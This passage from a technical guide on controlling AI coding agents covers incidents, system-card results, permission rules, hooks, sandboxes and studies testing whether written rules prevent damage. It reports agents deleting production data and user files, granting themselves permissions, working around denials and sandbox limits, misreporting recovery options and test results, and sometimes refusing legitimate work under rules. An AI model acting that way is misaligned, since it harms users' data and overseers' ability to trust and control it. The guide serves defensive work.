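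The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database, would not work. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. He suspected that the agent either had made up its answer or did not know about the recovery options. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, which dates the event to 18 July, also mentions reports of invented test results and false data. Some of the press articles it collects put the number of fictitious users at 4,000.

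The database describes the event as a significant loss of data, while Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data. Both can be true if the records were missing for a time. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the deletion instead of relying on them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this "unacceptable". He didn't confirm the number of records or the agent's statements, but he did refer to the complaints about the code freeze. He announced three changes:

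- Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.
- It would improve its rollback system.
- It was building a mode in which users could plan and chat with the agent without risk to their code.

The freeze appears to have been only an instruction, since it didn't stop the commands. Separate development and production databases would have stopped them if the agent had no production credentials. A clearer rule about asking for approval might not have helped, because Lemkin had already required it.

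The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on recovering the records or overwritten them with new data. After an accident, the developer should stop the agent and look for backups in the platform's settings or ask the provider. Before a deletion, the developer should check the agent's claims about recovery in the same way.

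### Training a model to leave other people's work alone

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files during the session. An agent that finds a changed file may treat the change as an error and revert it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained against this. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex terminal tool telling the agent to clarify such conflicts with the user.

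To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test in which the agent has to finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. For GPT-5.6 it removed the extra cautious instructions it had used with earlier models and relied on training instead, partly to let the agent work more independently. The GPT-5.6 card gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Data preserved | Data preserved and task correct |
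|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's first score as slightly below that of GPT-5.5. Sol's failure rate was 0.17, about 40% higher than GPT-5.5's 0.12. OpenAI planted the conflicting edits to make the test hard, so these aren't the rates for ordinary work, and it doesn't give error margins. But the newer model was no safer on this test, and the smaller, cheaper models did worse.

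OpenAI also found more serious misbehaviour when it simulated Sol's use inside the company. It replayed the start of earlier sessions, had Sol continue them, and used a monitor to grade the results. Sol reached the second-highest severity level more often than GPT-5.5. That level covers actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence was part of the cause, and it advises users to supervise long sessions.

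In July 2026 users reported such accidents in their own work. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task, and that Sol destroyed a developer's production database while running tests nobody had requested. Vaughan writes that every reported case involved full access without a sandbox. OpenAI explained that in this mode the model sometimes tried to redirect `$HOME`, which holds the path of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder and then deleted the real one by mistake. Checking the exact path before deleting could have exposed the error.

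Anthropic's evidence on overeager coding agents consists mostly of individual cases. Besides the deleted branches, its incident log lists incidents in which one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and another attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes these to models taking more initiative than the user intended, a pattern it also documented in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

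### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to take care with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a text that lists when the agent must stop for approval. It also used varied examples to teach the model how to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for how its models should behave. The Astra card compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol, and lower figures are better throughout:

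| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, without the confirmation policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Agent tried to get around a denial by Codex's automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Agent tried to get around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |

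The first four rows come closest to directly testing a written confirmation rule, because OpenAI ran each model with and without the text. For Sol, the policy removed the observed destructive actions and more than halved the misaligned outcomes. Astra already had few, and the policy made little difference. The tasks involved email, browsers and other office software, not coding, and had ambiguous instructions and similar-looking targets. Because of this, and because OpenAI had trained Astra to follow such policies, a line in a project's AGENTS.md might have less effect.

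Explicit wording also helped in the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

OpenAI repeated the simulation of internal use with 54,218 coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at the second-highest level of severity, about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. At Astra's rate, a company that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a week would see such an action about every eleven days, though its tasks and safeguards may differ from OpenAI's. In one flagged case, a user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected services and turned off approval for individual actions. A rule requiring confirmation should therefore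 also forbid the agent from changing the approval settings.

Some of the improvement could be due to Astra suspecting that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model showed such signs. This supports the claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

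In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. So a good score for one model is weak evidence about its successor, even within the same family. By 23 November OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT (MacRumors, 2026), and the scores above don't apply to that model.

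## Choosing which rules to enforce outside the model

A team can't retest every written rule each time a vendor replaces the model, so a rule that must always be followed needs a control that doesn't depend on the model. Branch protection and push protection are two such controls, but they act only when something reaches the server. They can't stop an agent from deleting a folder on the developer's machine, so the control for that has to be in the program that runs the agent or in the operating system.

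Suppose the agent runs short of disk space while working on the online shop and tries to run `rm -rf data/old`, which deletes a folder and its contents. The folder is inside the project, but Git doesn't track it, and it holds the only copy of some sample orders. In Claude Code, a permission rule, a hook and a sandbox would each handle this command differently.

### Deny and ask rules

A permission rule is a line in a settings file that names a tool and, usually, a pattern for the command or file:

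```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(rm *)"]
  }
}
```

When the model requests `rm -rf data/old`, Claude Code checks the command against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. Here the command matches the ask rule `Bash(rm *)`, so Claude Code shows a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, if the team moves that rule to the deny list, Claude Code refuses the command without asking anyone.

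A specific rule doesn't take priority over a broad one. With `Bash(rm *)` on the deny list, no allow rule can make an exception for `rm -rf build/`, so a team that wants exceptions needs an ask rule or a hook. A deny rule in any settings file also overrides an allow rule in any other. However, on a machine without managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, a mod (a plugin that runs inside Claude Code) can approve an action that a deny rule blocks, so developers should install only mods they trust.

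### Hooks

A hook is usually a script that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in a session. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call and can refuse it. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* follows a recursive delete through such a hook, and our command would take the same route:

1. The model requests `rm -rf data/old`.
2. Claude Code finds a hook registered for shell commands and checks that the command matches the hook's filter, `Bash(rm *)`.
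3. It passes the command to the script.
4. The script finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns a refusal with a reason.
5. Claude Code blocks the command and shows the model the reason.

If the script finds nothing to block, it exits without returning a decision and the normal permission rules apply. A script can also check things that a pattern can't, such as whether Git tracks any files in the folder or whether a build can recreate it. It could therefore let the agent delete `build/` and still protect `data/old`.

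A broken hook usually lets the command through. Programs conventionally exit with code 1 to report a failure, but Claude Code normally treats that code as a fault in the hook and carries on. To refuse a command, the script has to exit with code 2 or return a valid refusal. The command also goes through if someone mistypes the script's path or the script exceeds its time limit (ten minutes by default). Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to `"block"` so that these failures stop the command. Anthropic still recommends permission rules for hard limits, because the filter that decides whether a hook runs is best-effort.

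### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses a running process can reach, however the command is worded. The same limits apply to every program that process starts. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. When it is on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. They can still read most files on the computer, including credential files unless the developer blocks access to them.

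The sandbox therefore wouldn't protect `data/old`, because the folder is inside the project. Its auto-allow mode could even remove a safeguard, because most sandboxed commands then run without a prompt, despite any general rule to ask before every shell command. According to Anthropic, a specific ask rule still works, and deletions that Claude Code recognises as aimed at a critical path still go through the normal permission checks.

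If the agent instead tried to delete `~/exports`, outside the project, the operating system would refuse. The table compares the two deletions, with each control used alone:

| Control | `rm -rf data/old` | `rm -rf ~/exports` |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule for `rm` | Claude Code refuses | Claude Code refuses |
| Ask rule for `rm` | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| Hook against recursive deletes | The hook refuses and gives a reason | The hook refuses and gives a reason |
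| Sandbox in auto-allow mode | The command runs without a prompt | The operating system refuses |

If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, the developer or a classifier decides, or the command runs without approval. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A team that wants the sandbox's limits to always apply should set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, which turns off these retries. It should also set `failIfUnavailable` to `true`, because otherwise Claude Code runs commands unprotected if the sandbox can't start.

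A sandbox should limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and that one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Claude Code's sandbox can also hide credentials from shell commands. In its masking mode, a command receives a placeholder, and a proxy inserts the real credential only in requests to approved hosts.

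The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. The developer can restrict those too by running the whole program in a container or virtual machine, but Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to the project folder can still modify the code there.

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox that has no network access and is usually limited to the current workspace. A separate approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask. Under `on-request`, Codex asks before going beyond the sandbox, while under `never` it doesn't ask. An unattended agent can therefore run without prompts and still be limited by the sandbox, as long as the developer doesn't also select full access. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that combine file and network rules for a task, including on native Windows. For its own staff, OpenAI permits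 only the read-only and workspace modes and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

### How many written rules have a matching control

Some written rules correspond directly to one of these settings. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many, using security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files found through a GitHub search on 14 August 2026. The sample isn't random, because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for such a search, ranked by relevance. Most of the projects were new, and 58% of those with security rules had no stars.

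A program split the files into lines and sentences and kept as candidates the 4,661 that contained words such as "must", "never" or "do not". Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether breaking each one could cause a security or privacy harm, and whether Claude Code had a built-in control for it. The model used a fixed table of documented controls, including permission rules and sandbox settings. Yan left out hooks because they require code or rely on another model's judgement.

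A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and whose approval it needs. A control that also blocked many safe actions didn't count. "Do not run `rails credentials`" has a match because a deny rule can block that command. No built-in control reads the contents of a commit, so "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match.

The model labeled 870 candidates as security rules and found a control for 144 of them. Two security practitioners independently checked 180 candidates without seeing the model's answers, and then settled their disagreements. The share with a matching control depends mainly on how strict the standard is:

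| Standard | Rules with a matching control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's labels | 16.6% | 12.5% to 21.4% |
| One practitioner, loose standard | 14.3% | 7.6% to 23.4% |
| Both practitioners, strict standard | 4.4% | 2.6% to 6.7% |

Under the loose standard, a control only had to apply to the right command, file or domain. Yan treats the strict figure as the main result and gives a range of about 4% to 16%. The practitioners gave the same answer on matching controls for 111 of the 115 candidates that both considered security rules.

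The interval around 4.4% is probably too narrow, though. The practitioners accepted 21 of the 60 matches they checked and found none among the other 120 candidates. Half of those 120 came from the much larger group the model had labeled as unrelated to security, so each represented about 63 others. A single match in that half would have raised the estimate to about 10%. The interval was calculated by resampling the same 180 candidates, so it can't account for matches that a larger sample might have found.

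The extraction also missed many rules. A practitioner read 50 complete files and found 95 eligible security rules. The program had caught 63 of them (66.3%, 95% interval 48.8% to 82.0%). It mostly missed rules that were written as plain statements, split across headings or worded without any of the chosen terms. Nobody knows whether the missed rules have matching controls more or less often than the ones it caught.

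Whether a rule counts as a match can also be a close call. Yan accepts an ask rule as a match for "commit and push only when asked" but rejects it for publishing a package "only when cutting a release", because the prompt would appear every time. In both cases a person would decide, so another researcher might reasonably have accepted both.

A team may still enforce a rule without a match through its own hooks or server checks, which the study didn't examine. The model labeled 51.3% of the security rules as having no built-in control but being automatically checkable with custom code. No person verified that figure, but it suggests that hooks and scanners could enforce many more rules than settings alone.

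### No feedback after writing a rule

Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel". A developer who writes "never put customer secrets in logs" there gets no feedback on whether any software will enforce it, whereas faulty code may cause a compiler error or a failed test. The instruction looks just like one that a deny rule could enforce, so she may believe she has protection that doesn't exist.

A rule's wording doesn't help a reader tell whether it has a matching control. By the model's labels, 23% of the rules with "never" had one, as did 19% of those with "do not" and 7% of those with "must", though the intervals are wide. Strong language emphasizes a rule to the agent but doesn't add a control.

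Yan proposes that the tools mark each rule as enforced or advisory and record when it would have applied. Until they do, the developer has to work out herself which rules are enforced. The `/permissions` command in Claude Code lists the active permission rules and the file each came from. To test a hook that protects files, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to add a comment to `.env` and confirming that Claude Code blocks the edit. Most controls can be tested similarly, by having the agent attempt a prohibited action on a disposable copy. This also reveals a hook that never starts.

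### Which rules software can decide

Whether software can enforce a rule depends on whether it can observe everything the rule mentions:

| Rule | Can software decide? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not push to main | Exactly | Every push tells the server which branch it would change |
| Keep pull requests under 300 lines | Exactly | Git can count the lines |
| Do not read this file | In part | No single setting covers every program that can open it |
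| Never commit a credential | In part | Scanners recognise only some credentials |
| Ask before deleting data that nobody can restore | In part | Software can recognise a delete command but not the value of the data |
| Keep the change focused | By judgement | The answer depends on what the task needs |

The server can enforce the first rule exactly because it checks the push itself. A deny rule for `git push` on the developer's machine is less exact because it checks only the text of a command. A team can therefore enforce the same instruction strongly or weakly, depending on where it puts the control.

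A rule against reading a file needs more than one control. A `Read` deny rule covers Claude Code's file tools and the file commands it recognises in the shell, but not every program that might open the file. The sandbox can stop shell commands and the programs they start from reading the file, but it doesn't apply to the file tools. Using both blocks most ways of reading the file. Hooks and MCP servers can still read it, so the team should keep highly sensitive information out of the agent's environment.

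"Keep the change focused" has no such technical solution. A script can count files and lines, but it can't determine whether the tax fix required a new price function. A Claude Code hook can send this question to a second model, which separates the check from the agent doing the work. But Anthropic's classifier shows that a model's judgement can be wrong, so a reviewer still has to decide.

If a violation would be disastrous but software can't check the exact rule, the team can enforce a broader one. For example, Claude Code can't determine whether a release is due, but it can block all package publishing and leave each release to a person. Under Yan's strict standard, this isn't a match because it also blocks legitimate releases. Publishing by hand may be only a minor inconvenience for a team that releases twice a month.

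### What enforcement costs

Controls also block legitimate work. A deny rule for `rm` stops the agent from deleting old build output. In Claude Code's sandbox, ordinary SSH connections and most database drivers can't reach the network, even when the developer has approved the host. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an older version of the documentation, also lists `docker` as incompatible and warns that some file operations may be slower.

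The developer can exclude a tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with the developer's full access. Allowing the tool one more folder or network host, and keeping the other limits, is often enough. Too many obstacles can also make people turn the controls off, as many users of Claude Code have done with permission prompts.

Someone also has to maintain the settings. If a project moves its private files to a new folder, a deny rule for the old path no longer protects them. In a project's settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects the project's `secrets` folder, but in a user's personal settings the same line refers to a folder inside `~/.claude`. Anthropic says that adding a `.claudeignore` file to hide files has no effect. A team that uses both Claude Code and Codex has to keep two sets of settings consistent.

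A more basic limit of command patterns is that they match only the forms they describe, and the same operation can usually take more than one form. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny or ask rule for a command covers the form the agent usually produces and isn't a security boundary around the program. Adding patterns catches more ordinary mistakes but never makes the list complete. If an operation must never happen, the team needs to remove the access it requires by restricting the sandbox or the agent's credentials.

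### Keeping the written rule beside the control

A refusal tells the agent that one command failed, but the agent still has a task to finish. A deny rule consists of a tool name and a pattern, with no space for a reason, so the agent may look for a workaround, as it may after a rejected push. The written rule should therefore explain the control and offer an alternative:

> Do not delete folders recursively. A hook blocks commands that do this because some folders contain files that Git does not track. Move the folder to `holding/` instead and list it in your final reply. If the hook blocks a command, do not try to get the same result another way.

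The hook can include the same advice in its refusal, so the agent sees it when it's needed. The instruction file can prevent the attempt, and it covers deletions that the hook doesn't detect. Yan cites a review in which removing one sentence about a task's scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The result is second-hand and the review didn't test this kind of rule, but it suggests that even a short explanation can change how an agent behaves.

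If a deny rule names a tool without a pattern, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's context, so the instruction file doesn't need a rule against using it. The file may still need instructions for doing the work without that tool.

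## Testing whether the rules reduce damage

A team has to count accidents to find out whether its rules and controls prevent them. Compliance and task success are easier to measure, but neither is a good substitute. An agent can follow a rule and still do damage, like the one that deleted 48,218 files after its user told it to work on a copy. It can also break a rule harmlessly, for example by trying to push to a main branch that the server protects.

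An agent can finish its task and do damage in the same run. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to move an old database to a new schema. All four wrote the migration script, and all four copied the production database's connection string, which contained fake credentials, into it instead of reading it from an environment variable. A test that only ran the script would have counted four successes. *SNARE* therefore records both whether the agent completed the task and whether it did something the user hadn't authorised. A test of a written rule also needs to record whether the agent followed the rule.

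### Why incident reports give no rate

To work out what a rule prevents, you need to know how many sessions ran with it, how many ran without it, and how many in each group ended in damage. The reports on PocketOS and Replit describe one damaging session each. Nobody writes articles about sessions in which an agent found an administrator's key but obeyed a rule against using it, or counts the sessions that went well without such a rule. The same headline could therefore appear whether a rule prevents 99 accidents in 100 or none.

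Incident reports help a team choose what to test, because they describe shortcuts that agents have actually taken. To measure how often agents take those shortcuts, the team needs to run the same tasks with and without the rule and count every run.

### Stating the limits of a task

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 76 tasks that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. The versions differed only in whether they included a block called "Scope of consent", which spelled out what the user had authorised. This appears to be the experiment that Yan cites second-hand.

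The table gives the share of runs in which Claude Code took an unauthorised action, meaning that it changed something or read a sensitive file without permission:

| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder. The folder held two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Without the statement, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

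These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain. MiniMax's rate without the statement was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another. For GLM-4.6, the effect shrank from 17.1 percentage points on the 76 hand-picked tasks to 2.6 on a set of 500 that also varied the files, phrasing and traps. The researchers treat the larger figure as an upper limit. The statement was also part of the request, so the result may not apply to a line in an instruction file.

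The rate of overstepping also depended on the tool. On the 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing. *SNARE*, a later study by largely the same group, reports the opposite ranking, with 19.6% in Claude Code and 42.8% in OpenHands.

Several changes in method could explain the reversal. *SNARE* also counts any file the agent added or deleted without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change. It adds text that encourages the agent to overstep, and it directs more runs to the kinds of task that have already caused violations. *SNARE* therefore describes its overall figure, 19.51% of 10,000 runs, as the rate at which its method can provoke such behaviour, not the rate in ordinary work.

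### One rules file at four boundaries

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, which also measured how a rules file affects task success, comes closer to the accidents described in earlier sections. Its author built five small projects around each of four boundaries:

- The approved web address refuses the agent's request, and an old address marked "do not use" would complete the job.
- The agent's token has expired or belongs to another environment. A file the task doesn't need contains a token with broad access, and the documentation describes a destructive administrator command.
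- A document, code comment or other text tells the agent to send its token to a different address.
- A file recommends an invented package for a job that Python's standard library can do.

Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model) each worked on every project under three conditions: no instruction file, a file of about 300 words that included a rule about the boundary, and a neutral file of similar length without any checkable rule. All 180 runs used simulated services and had permission prompts turned off.

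In the no-file and rules-file runs, a simple filter, or gate, blocked and logged forbidden requests to the service at the first three boundaries. The author had planned to repeat these runs without the gate, but a script error left only the gated ones. They therefore show how often agents tried to cross a boundary, not how often they would have succeeded. The neutral-file runs had no gate.

Each cell in the table gives the number of runs, out of 15, in which an agent made a forbidden request or added the invented package:

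| Boundary | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused address | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive command | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Planted instruction | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Invented package | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the three gated boundaries, agents tried to cross in 3 of 45 runs without a file and 2 of 45 with the rules file. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every one. Five attempts are too few to tell whether the rules file halved the attempts or made no difference. The neutral-file runs don't help, because agents in those runs never encountered the gate.

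One secondary result does suggest that a rule changed behaviour. In the projects with the destructive command, the broad token reached the service in all five of OpenCode's runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. It reached the service in none of the five runs with a rule against using credentials the agent hadn't received for the task, although in one of them OpenCode tried an administrator's token from a backup file and the gate blocked the request. The content of the rule probably mattered, since the neutral file made little difference, but the result covers only one agent and five runs per condition.

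The rules file did not make agents ask for confirmation more often before the destructive command. They asked in 8 of 15 runs with the file and 11 of 15 without it.

### Fifteen rules from 461 failures

*AgentGuard* reports a much larger effect. Its researchers condensed 461 records of failed runs into 15 rules, using the five-field template described earlier. They then gave Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, a small model, 100 tasks in one Python project. The agent did each task three times with the rules and three times without, for 600 runs. The rules were only text in the model's context and did not block any actions.

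| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Provoking step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task done properly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Each task contained a step designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The 69.0% is therefore not the failure rate in ordinary work. "Abnormal" also includes behaviour other than damage, such as claiming success without evidence.

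Chance could explain the drop in completed work (95% interval from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3), but not the rise in unnecessary refusals. The rules prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, and in 29 of those the agent also left legitimate work undone. A team that counts only prevented violations would miss this unfinished work.

The experiment probably overstates how much the rules would reduce damage elsewhere. The test tasks came from the same collection as the failures and contained the same kinds of provocation. The reviewers could also tell from the logs which runs had the rules. Since no runs used irrelevant text of the same length, any reminder to be careful might have produced part of the improvement.

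### Rules that tell the agent to stop

Some open-source projects have rules about contributions made with AI. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents 106 issues from 49 such projects and checked one rule in each run. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four:

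| Rule | No help | Rule quoted in the instruction file | After one message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 20% to 77% | 55% to 97% |
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 8% to 92% | 90% to 100% |
| Do not contribute with AI | 0% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 23% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0% to 33% |

The first column mostly measures whether agents look for rules. When the tool did not load the rule automatically, agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs.

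Yang and colleagues found that quoting the rule about checks barely changed compliance, while a message after the violation raised it to at least 90%. A script that checks the agent's work and returns an error could send such a message automatically. The researchers conclude that reminders and quotations are enough to fix compliance with the rules on both disclosure and checks, but their figures support this only for disclosure, and not for every agent.

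The agents almost never gave up a banned contribution. GPT-5.5 kept its work in all 30 cases, even after it received a message quoting the ban and asking it to withdraw. The results on whether agents leave a step to a person are less certain because each agent had only nine or ten runs.

The zero for banned contributions should also be read with some caution, because the agents worked in a sandbox where commits and a pull request description counted as a contribution. An agent could reasonably prepare a fix and let its user decide whether to submit it. But that doesn't explain why agents kept the work after they were directly asked to withdraw it.

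The study didn't measure damage, but a rule such as "ask before deleting anything" also requires the agent to stop before it finishes its task. The results are a reason to test such rules separately from rules that add a step.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference in effect size probably comes from how often agents misbehaved without the rule. In *AgentGuard*, a small model took an abnormal action in 69.0% of runs, so the rules had a lot to prevent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, newer models made only three forbidden attempts in 45 runs without a file. Even a perfect rule could have prevented only those three, so an experiment of that size could not have distinguished it from a useless one.

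The studies' results also differ on whether agents will stop. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents stopped at the refused address and reported the problem in 44 of 45 runs, leaving the job unfinished. In Yang and colleagues' study, they almost never stopped. An error from a server may be a clearer reason to stop than a project rule that conflicts with the user's request. The studies also used different models, and neither varied the source of the refusal while keeping everything else the same.

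All the experiments used tasks designed to test a particular rule or boundary, so their percentages can be used to compare conditions but not to predict accidents in a company's own work. Compliance rates from real commits don't solve this problem, because they come without comparison runs and miss most kinds of damage. A team that wants to know whether its own rule reduces damage has to test it on its own projects.

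### A procedure for testing one rule

Suppose the team behind the online shop wants to test the rule "Use only the credentials named in the task".

1. Define the damage as something a script can detect. Here, the damage is any request to the shop's services that uses a credential the task didn't name.
2. Make a disposable copy of the repository in a container, with a second disposable repository as its remote. A clone leaves out ignored and untracked files, so add realistic dummy versions of those too.
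3. Create dummy credentials, each with a different value, and a simulated service that logs which one it receives. Check that no real credentials remain. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the test program accidentally left API keys for four companies in the agents' environment, and one agent printed all of them.
4. Write tasks that make the forbidden shortcut tempting. For example, the named token has expired and an administrator's token is in an old backup file. Add some ordinary tasks to see whether the rule makes the agent refuse legitimate work.
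5. Run every task with the rule, without it, and with a neutral sentence of the same length. Change nothing else, and mix the order of the runs.
6. Repeat each task several times, starting from a fresh copy each time. Record the tool version, the text of the instruction file and the model that actually ran.
7. Check the final state and the service's log. Then record whether the agent followed the rule, whether it finished the task and whether it did damage.

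The request in step 4 should be as short and vague as the ones developers normally type. If it explains the limits of the task, the agent may behave well with or without the rule, as Claude Code mostly did in Qu and colleagues' experiment.

Before the main test, someone should do each task by hand twice, once carefully and once carelessly. The detection script should flag damage only in the careless attempt. Qu and colleagues automate a similar check with scripted cautious, moderate and overeager runs, and discard tasks that don't separate them. Their script found every violation a person identified in a sample of 50 runs, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. A team should therefore read the log of every run its script flags.

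For rules about deletion, a simple comparison of the files is a good start:

```
find . -type f -not -path './.git/*' -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2 > /results/before.txt
# run the agent, then repeat the command with after.txt
diff /results/before.txt /results/after.txt
git ls-remote origin
```

The first command calculates a fingerprint of every file, including ignored ones, and `diff` lists those that the agent added, changed or deleted. The last command lists the latest commit on each branch of the remote, so the team can see whether main has changed. The `/results` folder must be somewhere the agent can't write. This comparison doesn't show which files the agent read, so testing a rule about reading requires an access log or the session log.

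The agent's own report can't replace these checks. OpenCode used the broad token in nine runs and didn't mention it in its final message in three of them. Some agents in Yang and colleagues' study wrote that all tests had passed when the command log contained no matching test.

The team needs two sets of runs, one with its enforced controls turned off inside the container to measure the rule by itself, and one with them on to estimate the risk that remains in daily use. It should label the sets clearly to avoid the mix-up in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*.

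The number of runs depends on the difference the team wants to detect. If violations fall from 40% to 10%, about 30 runs in each condition will usually reveal it. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 per condition. Tempting tasks reduce the number of runs needed because they raise the violation rate when the rule is absent. Thirty runs of one task are weak evidence about other tasks, so ten tasks with three runs each are a better choice.

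### How much risk a clean result leaves

Suppose the agent follows the rule in all 30 runs. If its true violation rate were 10%, the chance of 30 clean runs would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This result therefore narrowly rules out a violation rate of 10% at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 8%.

After *n* clean runs, the highest rate *p* that can't be ruled out is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For more than about 30 runs, 3/*n* is close enough. Yang and colleagues give a slightly higher limit of 11.6% for 30 runs without a success, because they use a two-sided interval.

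| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Violations at that rate in 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

If a team runs 1,000 sessions a month and the violation rate is 1%, it should expect about ten violations a month. A month without any would be extremely unlikely. The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 clean runs don't establish that.

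These figures assume that every session offers the same shortcut as the test. A more realistic estimate multiplies four numbers: the sessions per month, the share in which the shortcut is available, the violation rate, and the share of violations that get past the controls. With 1,000 sessions, a shortcut in one of every 20, a 1% violation rate and controls that stop nine violations in ten, the estimate is 0.05 damaging violations a month, or one every 20 months. Only the violation rate comes from the test. The team has to get the share of sessions with a shortcut from its session logs, and the share of violations that get past the controls by testing those controls.

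If the team rewrites the rule after a test reveals a violation, the count of clean runs restarts at zero because the earlier runs tested different wording. The team should also set aside some tasks that it never uses while revising the rule. Otherwise, the rule may work only on the tasks it was tuned to.

At the average cost and duration in *AgentGuard*, three hundred short runs would cost about $50 and take eight hours if run one after another. Larger models and longer tasks cost more. To rule out a damage rate of one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 runs without damage. If it can't accept some kinds of damage even that rarely, removing the agent's access makes more sense than continuing to test the rule.

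### When to repeat the test

The team should repeat the test whenever the model, the tool version, the instruction file, the permission settings or the credentials available to the agent change. Claude Code and OpenHands differed greatly with the same model, which shows that the tool matters too.

Some of these changes happen without the team choosing them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a test of Codex that was meant to use GPT-5.6 Sol but ran on GPT-6.1 Sol because no model was named at launch. Gemini CLI recorded two different models within single steps. A team should compare the model named in its session logs with the one it last tested.

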